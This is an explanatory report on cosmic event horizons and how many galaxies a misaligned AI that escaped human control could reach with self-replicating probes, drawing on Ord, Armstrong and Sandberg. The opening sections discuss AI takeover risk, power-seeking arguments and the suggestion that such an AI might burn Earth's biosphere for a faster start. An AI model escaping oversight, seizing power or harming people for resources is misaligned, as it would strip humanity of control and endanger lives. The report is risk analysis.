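# Cosmic horizons and how far a runaway AI could spread

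## What is the question, and what does it assume?

The universe is expanding, and for about the last six billion years the expansion has been speeding up. As a result, a traveller who left Earth today, even at the speed of light, could only ever reach a finite number of galaxies. Cosmologists call the limit of the traveller's reach the event horizon, and it lies about 16.5 billion light-years away. This limit matters to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because of a worst case in which an AI system on Earth escapes human control and launches probes in every direction. Each probe can land on a distant world, mine the material there and make copies of itself, which then launch further copies. The question is whether anything in physics would stop the spread.

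If the standard account of the universe is right, something does, though possibly not before the probes have reached billions of galaxies.

In this report, a runaway AI is a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) that has escaped human control and expands through space to gather resources for its own goals. This definition includes both a takeover and an expansion, and each needs separate support. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military, as reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Researchers take this possibility seriously. In November 2026 Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high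 risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

A takeover of that kind could begin and end on Earth. Expansion needs a further argument.

### Why would an AI expand?

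The usual argument, called instrumental convergence, goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Agents with very different final goals have uses for many of the same things. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips needs matter, and one whose goal is to settle questions in mathematics needs computers and energy to run them. Both are more likely to achieve their goals if they keep existing and nobody rewrites those goals. So we can guess that an AI will have a use for more resources even if we know nothing about its final goals.

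Most of the resources are in space, and an AI could reach them by building only a few self-copying probes, which would make more copies from material at each destination. Even an AI that cared only about one small region could use distant matter to run more computers or to build defences around that region. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them. Soares suggests that burning Earth's biosphere for fuel could speed up the AI's thinking or its probes, and a faster start would let it reach more galaxies before they cross the event horizon.

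This is an argument about what would be useful to an agent. Nobody has observed an AI, or anything else, spreading between galaxies.

The main doubt is whether agents will pursue power just because it would be useful to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims that the literature tends to conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that agents will pursue it to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and evidence for the first is not evidence for it. Misalignment alone does not establish the third claim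 either, since an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned.

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that agents would tend to avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 about a simplified agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour keeping more options open as favour closing them off. Shutdown closes off every other option, so most arrangements count against it. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that how it would act on reshuffled ones is a poor guide to its behaviour. He also offers a counterexample in which the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents should then prefer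 counting sheep to everything else on offer. Either this is a very easy way to remove the danger, or counting options is a poor way to predict what agents do.

Other papers reach intermediate conclusions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would still lean towards some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve its desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the range of outcomes, with their probabilities, that an agent can bring about, and shows that power is useful by default on several versions of that definition. But many situations cannot be ranked by how much power they give. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants the power to block a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the power to secure a few very good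 ones, so no single scale of power predicts the choices of both. Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near-certainty. Almost any goal makes that power attractive, unless the agent can expect to do very well without it or the drawbacks of trying to get it are too great.

The exception matters here because an AI that had already overcome all human opposition would be close to it. The scruples Thorstad describes would also restrain such an AI less. Taking over a lifeless galaxy robs nobody, so a concern for others that might stop an AI from taking over need not stop it from expanding afterwards. The argument for expansion, given a takeover, looks much stronger than the argument for the takeover, though it is not a proof. In a reply to Soares's post, Christiano suspects that most minds lack simple,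 coherent preferences, and an AI with messy ones might care about Earth in particular or lose interest in anything that takes a billion years. Such an AI would stay at home, so horizons matter only for an AI that expands.

### A stretching grid

Ord (2021) calculates how far such an expansion could go in *The Edges of Our Universe*, and the distances and dates below come from that paper. Only a few ideas are needed to understand the physics.

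The universe expands like a stretching rubber sheet printed with a grid, with a galaxy at each crossing. As the sheet stretches, every galaxy gets further from every other, though none of them moves across the grid. A galaxy three squares away recedes three times as fast as a galaxy one square away, and astronomers observe this pattern. The scale factor, written a(t), is the size of cosmic distances at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now, was close to 0 at the Big Bang 13.8 billion years ago, and will be 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled.

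Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor, a, which equals 1 today. It measures distance on a grid that expands with space, so it is often easier to use than an ordinary distance that keeps changing. A galaxy 5 billion light-years away today has a comoving distance of 5 billion light-years. When a = 2, the galaxy will be 10 billion light-years away in the ordinary sense, but its comoving distance will still be 5 billion light-years.

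Gravity keeps some things from being pulled apart as space stretches. Ord compares them to two weights on the rubber sheet, joined by a strong spring, that stay the same distance apart while the sheet grows underneath. Gravity holds together planets, galaxies, and collections of galaxies called bound groups. The Milky Way belongs to a bound group with 54 other members, the Local Group. An AI that started here would keep access to the Local Group however the universe expands, and expansion could only stop it from crossing between groups.

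How fast a(t) grows depends on what fills space. Matter slows the expansion through its gravity, but it thins out as space grows. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion accelerate. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM (Λ for a cosmological constant, CDM for cold dark matter), dark energy never thins out: every cubic light-year holds the same amount, however many cubic light-years there are. Leaving aside radiation, which mattered only early on, the model gives

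$$\left(\frac{\dot a}{a}\right)^2 = H_0^2\left(\frac{\Omega_m}{a^3}+\Omega_\Lambda\right)$$

The left side is the square of the universe's proportional growth rate, and H₀ is today's value of that rate. Ωₘ and Ω_Λ are the shares of matter and dark energy in the universe's present energy, about 0.3 and 0.7 in the round figures used in Davis and Lineweaver's *Expanding Confusion*. As the scale factor a grows, the matter term shrinks and the dark energy term stays constant, so the proportional growth rate approaches a constant and the expansion becomes exponential. According to Ord, the expansion slowed until about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang, has accelerated since, and will approach a rate at which distances double every 12 billion years.

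### How a galaxy can be out of reach for good

In a simplified version of that far future, space stays the same size for 12 billion years, then doubles in one jump, and the cycle repeats. A probe sets out at the speed of light for a galaxy 20 billion light-years away. It covers 12 billion light-years before the first jump, which doubles the remaining 8 billion to 16 billion. It covers another 12 billion before the second jump, which doubles the remaining 4 billion to 8 billion. It crosses those 8 billion and reaches the galaxy before the third jump.

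If the probe heads for a galaxy 30 billion light-years away, 18 billion remain after the first leg, and the jump doubles that to 36. After the second leg 24 remain, which become 48, and after the third 36 remain, which become 72. The gap keeps growing even though the probe never slows down. The limit is 24 billion light-years, where each jump restores exactly the distance the probe has just covered. Measured at today's scale, the probe's legs are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 24. When space stretches smoothly, the limit is smaller, about 17.3 billion light-years in the late universe.

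Expansion at a steady speed would not limit how far a probe could eventually travel. In an old puzzle, an ant crawls at one centimetre a second along a rubber rope that starts a kilometre long and stretches by another kilometre every second. The ant covers roughly a hundred-thousandth of the rope in the first second, half that fraction in the next, then a third, then a quarter. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, so the ant reaches the end, though it takes vastly longer than the age of the universe. Exponential expansion does limit the probe, because the fraction of the distance it covers halves with each doubling, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 2.

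For the real universe an integral replaces the series. In a short time dt light covers an ordinary distance c dt, which is worth c dt/a(t) on the grid, so light that leaves at time t₁ can reach a comoving distance of at most

$$\chi = c\int_{t_1}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

If this is finite, there is an event horizon.

The same integral gives conformal time, which measures time by the comoving distance that light covers. One conformal year passes while light crosses one comoving light-year. That takes an ordinary year at present and will take two when a = 2. Since light has only a finite comoving distance left to cover, the infinite future lasts a finite number of conformal years. In Ord's calculation, the whole history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the end of time, lasts 62.9 billion conformal years, of which 46.4 billion have passed. The remaining 16.5 billion put the event horizon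 16.5 billion comoving light-years away.

On a chart with comoving distance on the horizontal axis and conformal time on the vertical axis, every light ray is a straight line at 45 degrees. The rays leaving an event enclose its future light cone, which contains everything the event could affect, and the rays arriving at it enclose its past light cone, which contains everything that could have affected it. In a universe that did not expand, any two future light cones would eventually overlap. The chart for an accelerating universe has a top edge, which represents the infinite future, so future light cones that start far enough apart never overlap. A runaway AI's probes have to stay inside the future light cone of their launch.

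### Three assumptions

All of this assumes that nothing can outrun light. Many distant galaxies recede from Earth faster than light travels, but Davis and Lineweaver explain why this is consistent with relativity. Such a galaxy is at rest in its own neighbourhood while the space between it and Earth grows, and no observer anywhere ever overtakes a light beam. A spacecraft therefore could not use this kind of recession to outrun light. If a superintelligent AI did find a way to do so, the event horizon would not confine it.

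The calculation also assumes that dark energy stays constant. Measurements have fixed the parameters of ΛCDM, the model that makes this assumption, to about 1%, but Ord calls the model "not settled science" and warns that the limits may not hold if the expansion stops accelerating. If dark energy faded away, a light-speed probe that lasted long enough could reach any galaxy. If dark energy grew stronger, the reachable region would be smaller than Ord calculates.

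The last assumption is that the AI can build durable probes. To spread beyond the Local Group, a probe has to survive for millions of years between galaxies, brake when it arrives, and build a working outpost from what it finds. If no machine can do that, the AI's domain ends at the edge of the Local Group or well inside it, far short of the event horizon.

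## How far can anything leaving Earth now ever get?

Nothing that leaves Earth now can get beyond the event horizon, 16.5 billion light-years away. That distance comes from an integral that anyone can check on a pocket calculator. The same integral shows how much a delay would reduce the reach and when the last neighbouring galaxies will become unreachable.

### Calculating the horizon radius

The horizon radius, r_h, is the comoving distance to the event horizon: the integral of c dt/a(t) from today to the infinite future. That infinite upper limit is awkward, but a change of variable removes it. Let x = 1/a, so that x is 1 today, ½ when cosmic distances have doubled, and close to 0 in the far future. If H is the universe's proportional growth rate, then da/dt = aH, and dt/a becomes −dx/H. Putting in the expansion equation for ΛCDM gives

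$$r_{h} = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_{0}^{1}\frac{dx}{\sqrt{\Omega_\Lambda+\Omega_m x^3}}$$

In *Future and Origin of our Universe* (1999), the cosmologist Alexei Starobinsky used this form in an early statement that the volume of space "which our civilization may affect is finite".

In the new form, dark energy keeps the quantity under the square root from ever falling below Ω_Λ, so the function never exceeds 1/√Ω_Λ and the area under it between 0 and 1 is finite. Without dark energy, the function would be proportional to 1/x^{3/2}, which rises so steeply near x = 0 that the area is infinite. A universe containing only matter could therefore expand for ever and still have no event horizon. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Van Oirschot, Kwan and Lewis (2010) give the general rule that if the scale factor grows as tⁿ, an event horizon exists only when n is greater than 1, so the expansion must accelerate.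 Exponential growth meets this condition because it eventually outpaces every power of t.

Ord takes 1/H₀ as 14.4 billion years, which makes c/H₀ 14.4 billion light-years, and sets Ωₘ to 0.308 and Ω_Λ to 0.692. At x = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, the function equals 1.202, 1.198, 1.170, 1.103 and 1. Simpson's rule, a standard way to estimate the area under a curve from a few of its heights, gives an area of 1.1455. Multiplying this by 14.4 billion light-years gives 16.5 billion light-years.

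The third digit depends on the parameters. With the rounder values that Davis and Lineweaver use (0.3, 0.7 and a slightly faster present expansion), the same calculation gives about 15.9 billion light-years. The difference is about 3%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the subject.

### What lies inside the horizon

If the integral runs from the Big Bang to the present instead, it gives a radius of 46.4 billion comoving light-years for the observable universe, the region from which light could have reached Earth by now. This calculation needs a small extra term for radiation, which mattered in the early universe.

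Ord calls everything inside the event horizon the affectable universe. A ray of light from the Big Bang that is passing Earth now has the observable radius behind it and the affectable radius ahead of it. The two radii always add up to 62.9 billion light-years, the farthest that any light can ever travel, so the affectable radius shrinks by as much as the observable radius grows. When the universe was a billion years old, the observable radius was 19.3 billion light-years and the affectable radius was 43.6 billion. The two were equal at an age of about 4.1 billion years. Before then, a traveller could have set out for galaxies that nobody at the starting point could yet see.

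Less than 5% of the observable universe is still within reach today. The reachable region has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe, and volume grows as the cube of the radius, so the fraction is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 0.045. Ord uses an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years. This gives 17.5 billion galaxies within reach, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain, and 400 billion in the observable universe. If surveys have missed many small, faint galaxies, more galaxies are within reach, but the average one has fewer resources.

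Astronomers can tell which side of the horizon a galaxy is on from its redshift, the fraction by which the wavelength of its light has grown on the way here. Light that set out when cosmic distances were half their present size arrives with its wavelength doubled, a redshift of 1. A galaxy is at the horizon if the light now arriving from it has covered as much comoving distance as light leaving Earth now will ever cover. Starobinsky calculated that this corresponds to a redshift of 1.8 if Ωₘ is 0.3. Gudmundsson and Björnsson (2002), in *Dark Energy and the Observable Universe*, independently put it at 1.7. Telescopes routinely detect galaxies with much larger redshifts. In the Hubble Space Telescope's Extreme Deep Field, one of the deepest photographs of the sky, the nearest large galaxies are about 6 billion light-years away and the faintest dots about 30 billion. Ord notes that most of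 the places in the picture are already permanently out of reach.

Such galaxies are still visible because the light arriving now left them long ago. An observer on Earth who kept watching would never see them reach their present age. In *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy*, Loeb calculates that a galaxy with a redshift between 5 and 10 will remain visible only up to an age of 4 to 6 billion years. Its image will slow down, redden and fade as it approaches that age. Light takes as long to travel in one direction as in the other, so a signal from here could reach the galaxy only if it left before the universe passed roughly the same age, billions of years before the Earth formed.

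Ord lists nine boundaries around Earth. All except the Hubble radius follow from the observable radius (46.4 billion light years) and the affectable radius (16.5 billion light years) by adding, doubling or halving.

| Radius today (billion light-years) | What lies inside |
|---|---|
| 8.2 | Places that a light-speed traveller could reach and still return from |
| 14.4 | Galaxies receding more slowly than light (the Hubble radius) |
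| 16.5 | The affectable universe: places that something leaving here now could reach |
| 33.0 | Places whose own affectable universe overlaps ours |
| 46.4 | The observable universe: places whose light could have reached us by now |
| 62.9 | The eventually observable universe: places whose light could ever reach us here |
| 79.4 | The ultimately observable universe: places we could ever see, if we also travelled |
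| 109.3 | Places touched by events that have also touched us |
| 125.8 | Places with any causal connection to our location, at any time |

### Galaxies that recede faster than light

The horizon is 2.1 billion light-years beyond the Hubble radius, which is the distance (14.4 billion light-years) at which galaxies recede at the speed of light. Light leaving Earth today will reach every galaxy between the two, even though those galaxies are receding faster than light. People often mistake the Hubble radius for the limit because it seems obvious that nothing could catch such a galaxy.

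This follows without evaluating the integral. For every x below 1, the quantity under the square root is less than 1, so the function is greater than 1 and so is the area under its curve. The horizon radius must therefore be larger than the Hubble radius, c/H₀.

Light leaving Earth now can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light. For example, a galaxy 15.5 billion light-years away is receding at 1.08 times the speed of light. Light sent towards it covers one light-year a year, but expansion adds 1.08 light-years a year to the gap between the light and the galaxy, so at first the gap widens. Expansion exactly cancels the light's progress when the gap equals a distance called the Hubble radius. This radius grows because the universe's proportional growth rate is dropping as matter thins out. With Ord's parameters, the radius is growing by about 0.46 light-years a year, much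 faster than the gap. After about 3.4 billion years it overtakes the gap, at about 15.6 billion light-years. The gap then shrinks, and the light reaches the galaxy about 48 billion years from now.

Davis and Lineweaver use the same mechanism to explain how light from such galaxies reaches us. In their model, every galaxy with a redshift above about 1.46 is receding faster than light, and astronomers had observed hundreds of them by the time the paper appeared. So the Hubble radius is not a barrier to light. Galaxies with redshifts between roughly 1.5 and 1.8 are still within reach even though they are receding faster than light.

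Prominent physicists have made this mistake. Davis and Lineweaver collected examples from textbooks, popular books and research papers, including a remark by Richard Feynman that galaxies receding faster than light "would never be observable by hypothesis". Another is a paper by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman on the prospects for life in an ever-expanding universe, which treats the Hubble radius as the edge of what can ever be seen. Making the same mistake in a study of what a civilization or an AI could reach would leave out the shell between the Hubble radius and the horizon, which holds about a third of the affectable universe, or between 6 and 7 billion galaxies.

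A more recent paper, Alinea and Jadrin's *Percolation of 'Civilisation' in a Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2023), correctly treats the Hubble radius as a limit on travel in the universe it simulates, so it is not another example of the mistake. Alinea and Jadrin scattered 5,000 habitable planets at random inside a sphere and let a civilization spread from each planet to its nearest free neighbour, averaging the results over 500 runs. They write that in a universe dominated by dark energy, planets beyond the Hubble radius recede faster than light and are "impossible to reach". Their simulated universe expands purely exponentially, so its growth rate never falls and the Hubble radius never moves outwards to overtake light that starts beyond it. Van Oirschot and colleagues show that this is the only case in which the Hubble radius and the event horizon coincide. Alinea and Jadrin say explicitly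 that in a universe containing only matter, the Hubble radius does not prevent a civilization from spreading further. The real universe contains both matter and dark energy, and the two boundaries will merge only in the distant future, at an ordinary distance of about 17.3 billion light-years.

In the simulation, planets began to escape colonization when the travellers' horizon was still about three times the radius of the sphere. The civilization was hopping from neighbour to neighbour, and even if space did not expand, it needed 15.6 units of time to fill a sphere that a direct traveller could have crossed from centre to edge in 5. A horizon radius is the limit for a direct journey without stops, so time spent on detours reduces how far a civilization can get.

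### How fast the limit shrinks

Anyone who waits a year before leaving loses a year of travel. At today's scale that costs one comoving light-year, so the horizon radius is shrinking by one light-year a year. (The general rate is 1/a light-years a year, which slows as the universe grows.) The volume inside falls by about one part in 5 billion a year, or roughly 3 galaxies. The losses are lumpier than this average suggests, because a group or cluster of galaxies drops out of reach all at once. Ord gives the cost of longer delays:

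| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

These are round figures. Ord's parameters give losses nearer 17% for a billion years and 83% for ten billion, when the horizon radius would have shrunk to about 9.1 billion light-years. The percentages hardly depend on the traveller's speed, as long as it is above about 2% of the speed of light.

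The loss from delay is enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total. Soares suggests that an AI might burn the Earth's biosphere to get a faster start, but starting ten years earlier would add only about 30 galaxies to a total of 20 billion. An AI that valued every extra galaxy and placed no value on the Earth would still take them, so the argument holds for that kind of AI. But even a small liking for the Earth as it is could outweigh a gain of less than two parts in a billion. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, and the same is true of an equally small improvement in the odds of a successful launch. For the first few million years, an AI trying to reach more galaxies would therefore have much more reason to build good probes than to send them early.

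The journeys would take far longer than any plausible delay. At the speed of light, a civilization could reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. The last 1% lie close to the horizon, where expansion carries galaxies away almost as fast as light can approach them. Stars would still be burning at almost every destination, since the smallest red dwarfs last for trillions of years.

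### The era of isolation

By Ord's calculation, only the Local Group will still be within reach when the universe is 150 billion years old. Cosmic distances will then be about 2,750 times their present size, and the horizon radius will have shrunk to 6.3 million comoving light-years, less than three times the present distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Groups of galaxies elsewhere will become unreachable from one another at about the same time. Ord calls the time before this date the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

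By then the horizon will have settled at an ordinary distance of 17.3 billion light-years, and expansion will carry one group after another across it. A group now at comoving distance d crosses when the scale factor reaches 17.3 billion light-years divided by d. Since the scale factor doubles every 12 billion years, a group half as far away stays within reach for only 12 billion years longer. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster, is about 50 million light-years away, and with Ord's parameters it crosses when the universe is about 114 billion years old. *The expanding universe* (Pössel, 2017) gives a similar picture, with slightly different numbers, in which everything now at least 92 million light-years away will be beyond the horizon when the universe is 100 billion years old.

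These dates assume that galaxies keep their places on the comoving grid, but gravity moves them a little. Two teams ran simulations to see how much this matters. Nagamine and Loeb (2003), in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, started from a reconstruction of the real galaxies around us and simulated their motion until 84 billion years from now. Most of the movement was over within 30 billion years, and the pattern of clusters and voids then stayed fixed on the grid as the grid kept stretching. The Local Group is currently falling towards Virgo, and in the simulation it covered a good part of the comoving distance but never arrived. Virgo was the last cluster to cross the horizon, about 88 billion years from now. Nagamine and Loeb conclude that when the universe is about 100 billion years old, the only massive galaxy left within the horizon will be a merger of the Milky Way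 and Andromeda.

In *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003) simulated a larger, generic region and focused on which structures stay bound. Both teams found the same threshold: a region will stay bound if its density today exceeds the cosmic average by more than 17.6 times that average. The Local Group will stay bound because its density is more than 200 times the average. Virgo would need about a hundred times its actual mass to keep the Milky Way bound to it.

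Busha and colleagues then define isolation more strictly. An object becomes isolated when expansion would have stretched the largest region its gravity can hold to the size of the horizon. After that, even stray matter just beyond the object's gravitational hold is out of reach. Typical clusters become isolated when the universe is about 120 billion years old, Virgo at 132 billion and the Local Group at 175 billion. Lighter objects take longer because they hold smaller regions. A star that has escaped from its galaxy becomes isolated at 336 billion years, and a single particle between the galaxies at about 1,060 billion.

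The published dates for the Local Group's isolation run from about 100 to 175 billion years. Part of the spread comes from the stricter definition, and part from the horizon that Busha and colleagues assume. Their horizon is 12,600 megaparsecs, or about 41 billion light-years, more than twice the 17.3 billion that follows from Ord's parameters. Because expansion is exponential by then, the larger horizon adds only about 15 billion years to their dates. Without those extra years, their date for the Local Group's isolation is about 160 billion years, close to Ord's 150 billion.

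The Local Group's isolation is more certain than the merger of the Milky Way and Andromeda into one galaxy. Nagamine and Loeb's simulation had only 11 particles in the neighbourhood of the Local Group, too few to show a merger, so they inferred one from the two galaxies' masses and speed of approach. Sawala, Delhomelle and colleagues (2024), in *Apocalypse When?*, added the pull of the group's next largest members and found that the Large Magellanic Cloud, a satellite of the Milky Way, makes a merger less likely. They put the chance that the two galaxies would still be separate after 10 billion years at close to 50%. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System*, have since put the probability of a merger at 90% in their main model, most likely about 6.5 billion years from now. Either way, gravity keeps both galaxies in the Local Group. An AI that stayed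 at home until the era of isolation would have only the group's 55 galaxies, or whatever they had merged into by then, out of some 20 billion that it could have set out for today.

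## How much of that region could real probes reach?

Light leaving now could reach every galaxy within 16.5 billion light-years. Probes would reach less of that region, because they travel more slowly than light and have to stop when they arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute made the most detailed attempt to design such probes. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), they argue that a civilization with the energy of a single star could send a probe directly to every galaxy in range, and that the launches would take hours.

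They were writing about humans and aliens, but the design needs no crew. It assumes that engineers will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines will be able to do any task that anyone can do. A runaway AI would already have the intelligence but would still have to build the machines.

### The design

The probe's payload is the part that copies itself, called the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg look for upper and lower limits on its mass. Robert Freitas published a cautious design in 1980 with a replicator of 500 tonnes. At the other extreme, a bacterium weighs less than a trillionth of a gram, and a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Replication would be harder on an asteroid than it is for an acorn, so they settle on 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator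 arms. This is an educated guess, and they keep 500 tonnes as a fallback.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose powering the launches with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. Work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the power would launch rock into space, where factories would spend five years turning it into collectors, which would beam back power to lift more rock. Each square kilometre of collector would yield roughly 670 more every five years, so about six rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. If each round yielded only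 a tenth as much, the job would take about 15 years longer.

Fixed launchers then accelerate each probe, so it carries no fuel for departure. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest magnetic coilguns or lasers and assume 50% efficiency, but don't specify the engineering. A coilgun that accelerated probes at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel nearly as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to get them to 50% of the speed of light. To get them to 99%, the barrel would have to be longer than the distance from the Sun to Neptune. A laser needs no barrel, but its beam spreads. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, Bailer-Jones (2026) considers a ten-gram sail that has to reach 8.5% of the speed of light. Even with a 100-gigawatt laser, about 100,000 times as powerful as any long-running laser today, keeping most of the beam on the sail would take telescopes with a combined aperture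 of about a kilometre.

Braking is harder, because the probe has to carry its own brake. For a rocket with exhaust speed vₑ, the relativistic rocket equation is

$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\left(\frac{v_e}{c}\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

where Δv is the speed the rocket can shed, m₀ is its mass before braking and m₁ its mass afterwards. The mass ratio sits inside a logarithm, so the fuel needed grows exponentially with the speed. Armstrong and Sandberg take exhaust speeds of 4.0% of c for nuclear fission, 8.4% for fusion and 57% for antimatter. A fission rocket that has to stop a 30-gram replicator from 50% of c weighs 31 tonnes at the start. To stop it from 99%, the rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter. They therefore match each engine to a speed it can handle, round the masses up, and calculate how far each probe would get:

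| Launch speed | Brake | Mass at launch | Greatest reach | Galaxies in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 1.24 billion parsecs (4.0 billion light-years) | 116 million |
| 80% of c | Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 2.33 billion parsecs (7.6 billion light-years) | 762 million |
| 99% of c | Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 4.09 billion parsecs (13.3 billion light-years) | 4.13 billion |

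They also consider a one-kilogram probe with no braking rocket, launched at 99% of c. To allow for collisions with dust, they send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99%. The energy bill is as follows:

| Version | Total energy (joules) | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 50% of c | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
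| Fusion, 80% of c | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter, 99% of c | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket, 99% of c | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times are calculated from the Sun's whole output, with collectors that turn a third of it into useful power and launchers that waste half of that. Pulling Mercury apart would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, more than any of the four launches. Each replicator that arrived would build its own swarm and send slower probes to nearby stars, so two or three generations of copies could settle nearly every star in range.

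The large energy margin leaves the design room for error. Even during the 11,400-year launch, only about 34,000 of the 20 billion galaxies would pass beyond the horizon. But materials could run short before energy does. With a 500-tonne replicator, the fission version would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains.

### Coasting and re-accelerating

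These distances are much shorter than the launch speeds might suggest, because a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe, which coasts after launching at half the speed of light, gets about 4 billion light-years. Half the distance light can reach would be 8.25 billion.

A coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, even though no force acts on it. Suppose it passes one galaxy at half the speed of light and heads for another. Expansion is carrying the second galaxy away from the first, in the same direction as the probe, so the probe passes the second galaxy more slowly than it passed the first. Each later galaxy is receding faster still. The probe's momentum relative to its surroundings is inversely proportional to the scale factor, so it halves when cosmic distances double. The same effect stretches the wavelength of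 light. After one doubling, a probe launched at 50% of c is passing galaxies at 28%, while one launched at 99% is still passing them at 96%, because near the speed of light a large loss of momentum reduces speed only slightly.

Ord instead considers a probe that keeps its speed up, either with continuous thrust or by stopping along the way and setting off again. If it averages a fraction f of the speed of light, it can reach f times as far as light could, or f times the horizon radius. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, makes the same assumption in a model of self-spreading machines, where each galaxy they take over immediately sends out a new wave, so the front never slows.

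The published figures for coasting and re-accelerating probes are not directly comparable. Armstrong and Sandberg use older cosmological parameters, under which even light would get only about 15.5 billion light-years, and they count only "bright" galaxies, at less than half the density that Ord uses. Recalculated with Ord's parameters and a total of 20 billion galaxies, the comparison is:

| Speed | Reach if coasting (billion light-years) | Galaxies | Reach if re-accelerating (billion light-years) | Galaxies |
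|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 4.3 | 0.35 billion | 8.25 | 2.5 billion |
| 80% of c | 8.1 | 2.3 billion | 13.2 | 10 billion |
| 99% of c | 14.2 | 13 billion | 16.3 | 19 billion |

A re-accelerating probe's reach is proportional to its speed, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. Halving the speed cuts the number of reachable galaxies to an eighth. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe could reach about 20 million galaxies, a thousandth of the number reachable at light speed. For a coasting probe, lower speed reduces the reachable volume even more.

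Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights because launching a probe at a distant galaxy takes no more energy than launching one at a near galaxy, and a zigzag route wastes time. This is a reasonable choice at 99% of c, but at 50% a direct flight misses about six of every seven galaxies that a re-accelerating probe could reach. Stops need not add much time either. A hop of 100 million light-years at 50% of c takes 200 million years, during which the probe loses about 1% of its speed, so a few thousand years spent building the next launcher would hardly matter. The hops can also be long enough that it is easy to find a galaxy close to the straight route.

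The drawback of making stops is that each one needs a working replicator, a new swarm and a new launcher. A direct flight to another galaxy needs one generation of copies, while a chain of hops might need 80. Critics of self-replicating probes argue that copying errors would build up over many generations until the machines failed. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects this argument on the grounds that a probe can protect the integrity of its instructions. Expansion continues as long as probes multiply faster than they fail. The paper also treats large self-replicating machines as within reach of present human engineering, though they are still only proposals.

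### Fuel that has to last a billion years

The rocket equation makes the mass of the braking stage very sensitive to exhaust speed, and Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of the two weakest parts of their design. Real proposals fall well short of the exhaust speeds they assume. Bailer-Jones reviews a fission rocket with an exhaust speed of 1.7% of c, less than half their figure. With that engine, a rocket that could stop 30 grams from half the speed of light would weigh about 2 billion tonnes instead of 31 tonnes. The most ambitious fusion concept in the review has an exhaust speed of 5% of c, and stopping the same payload from 80% of c would take about 100,000 tonnes instead of 14 tonnes.

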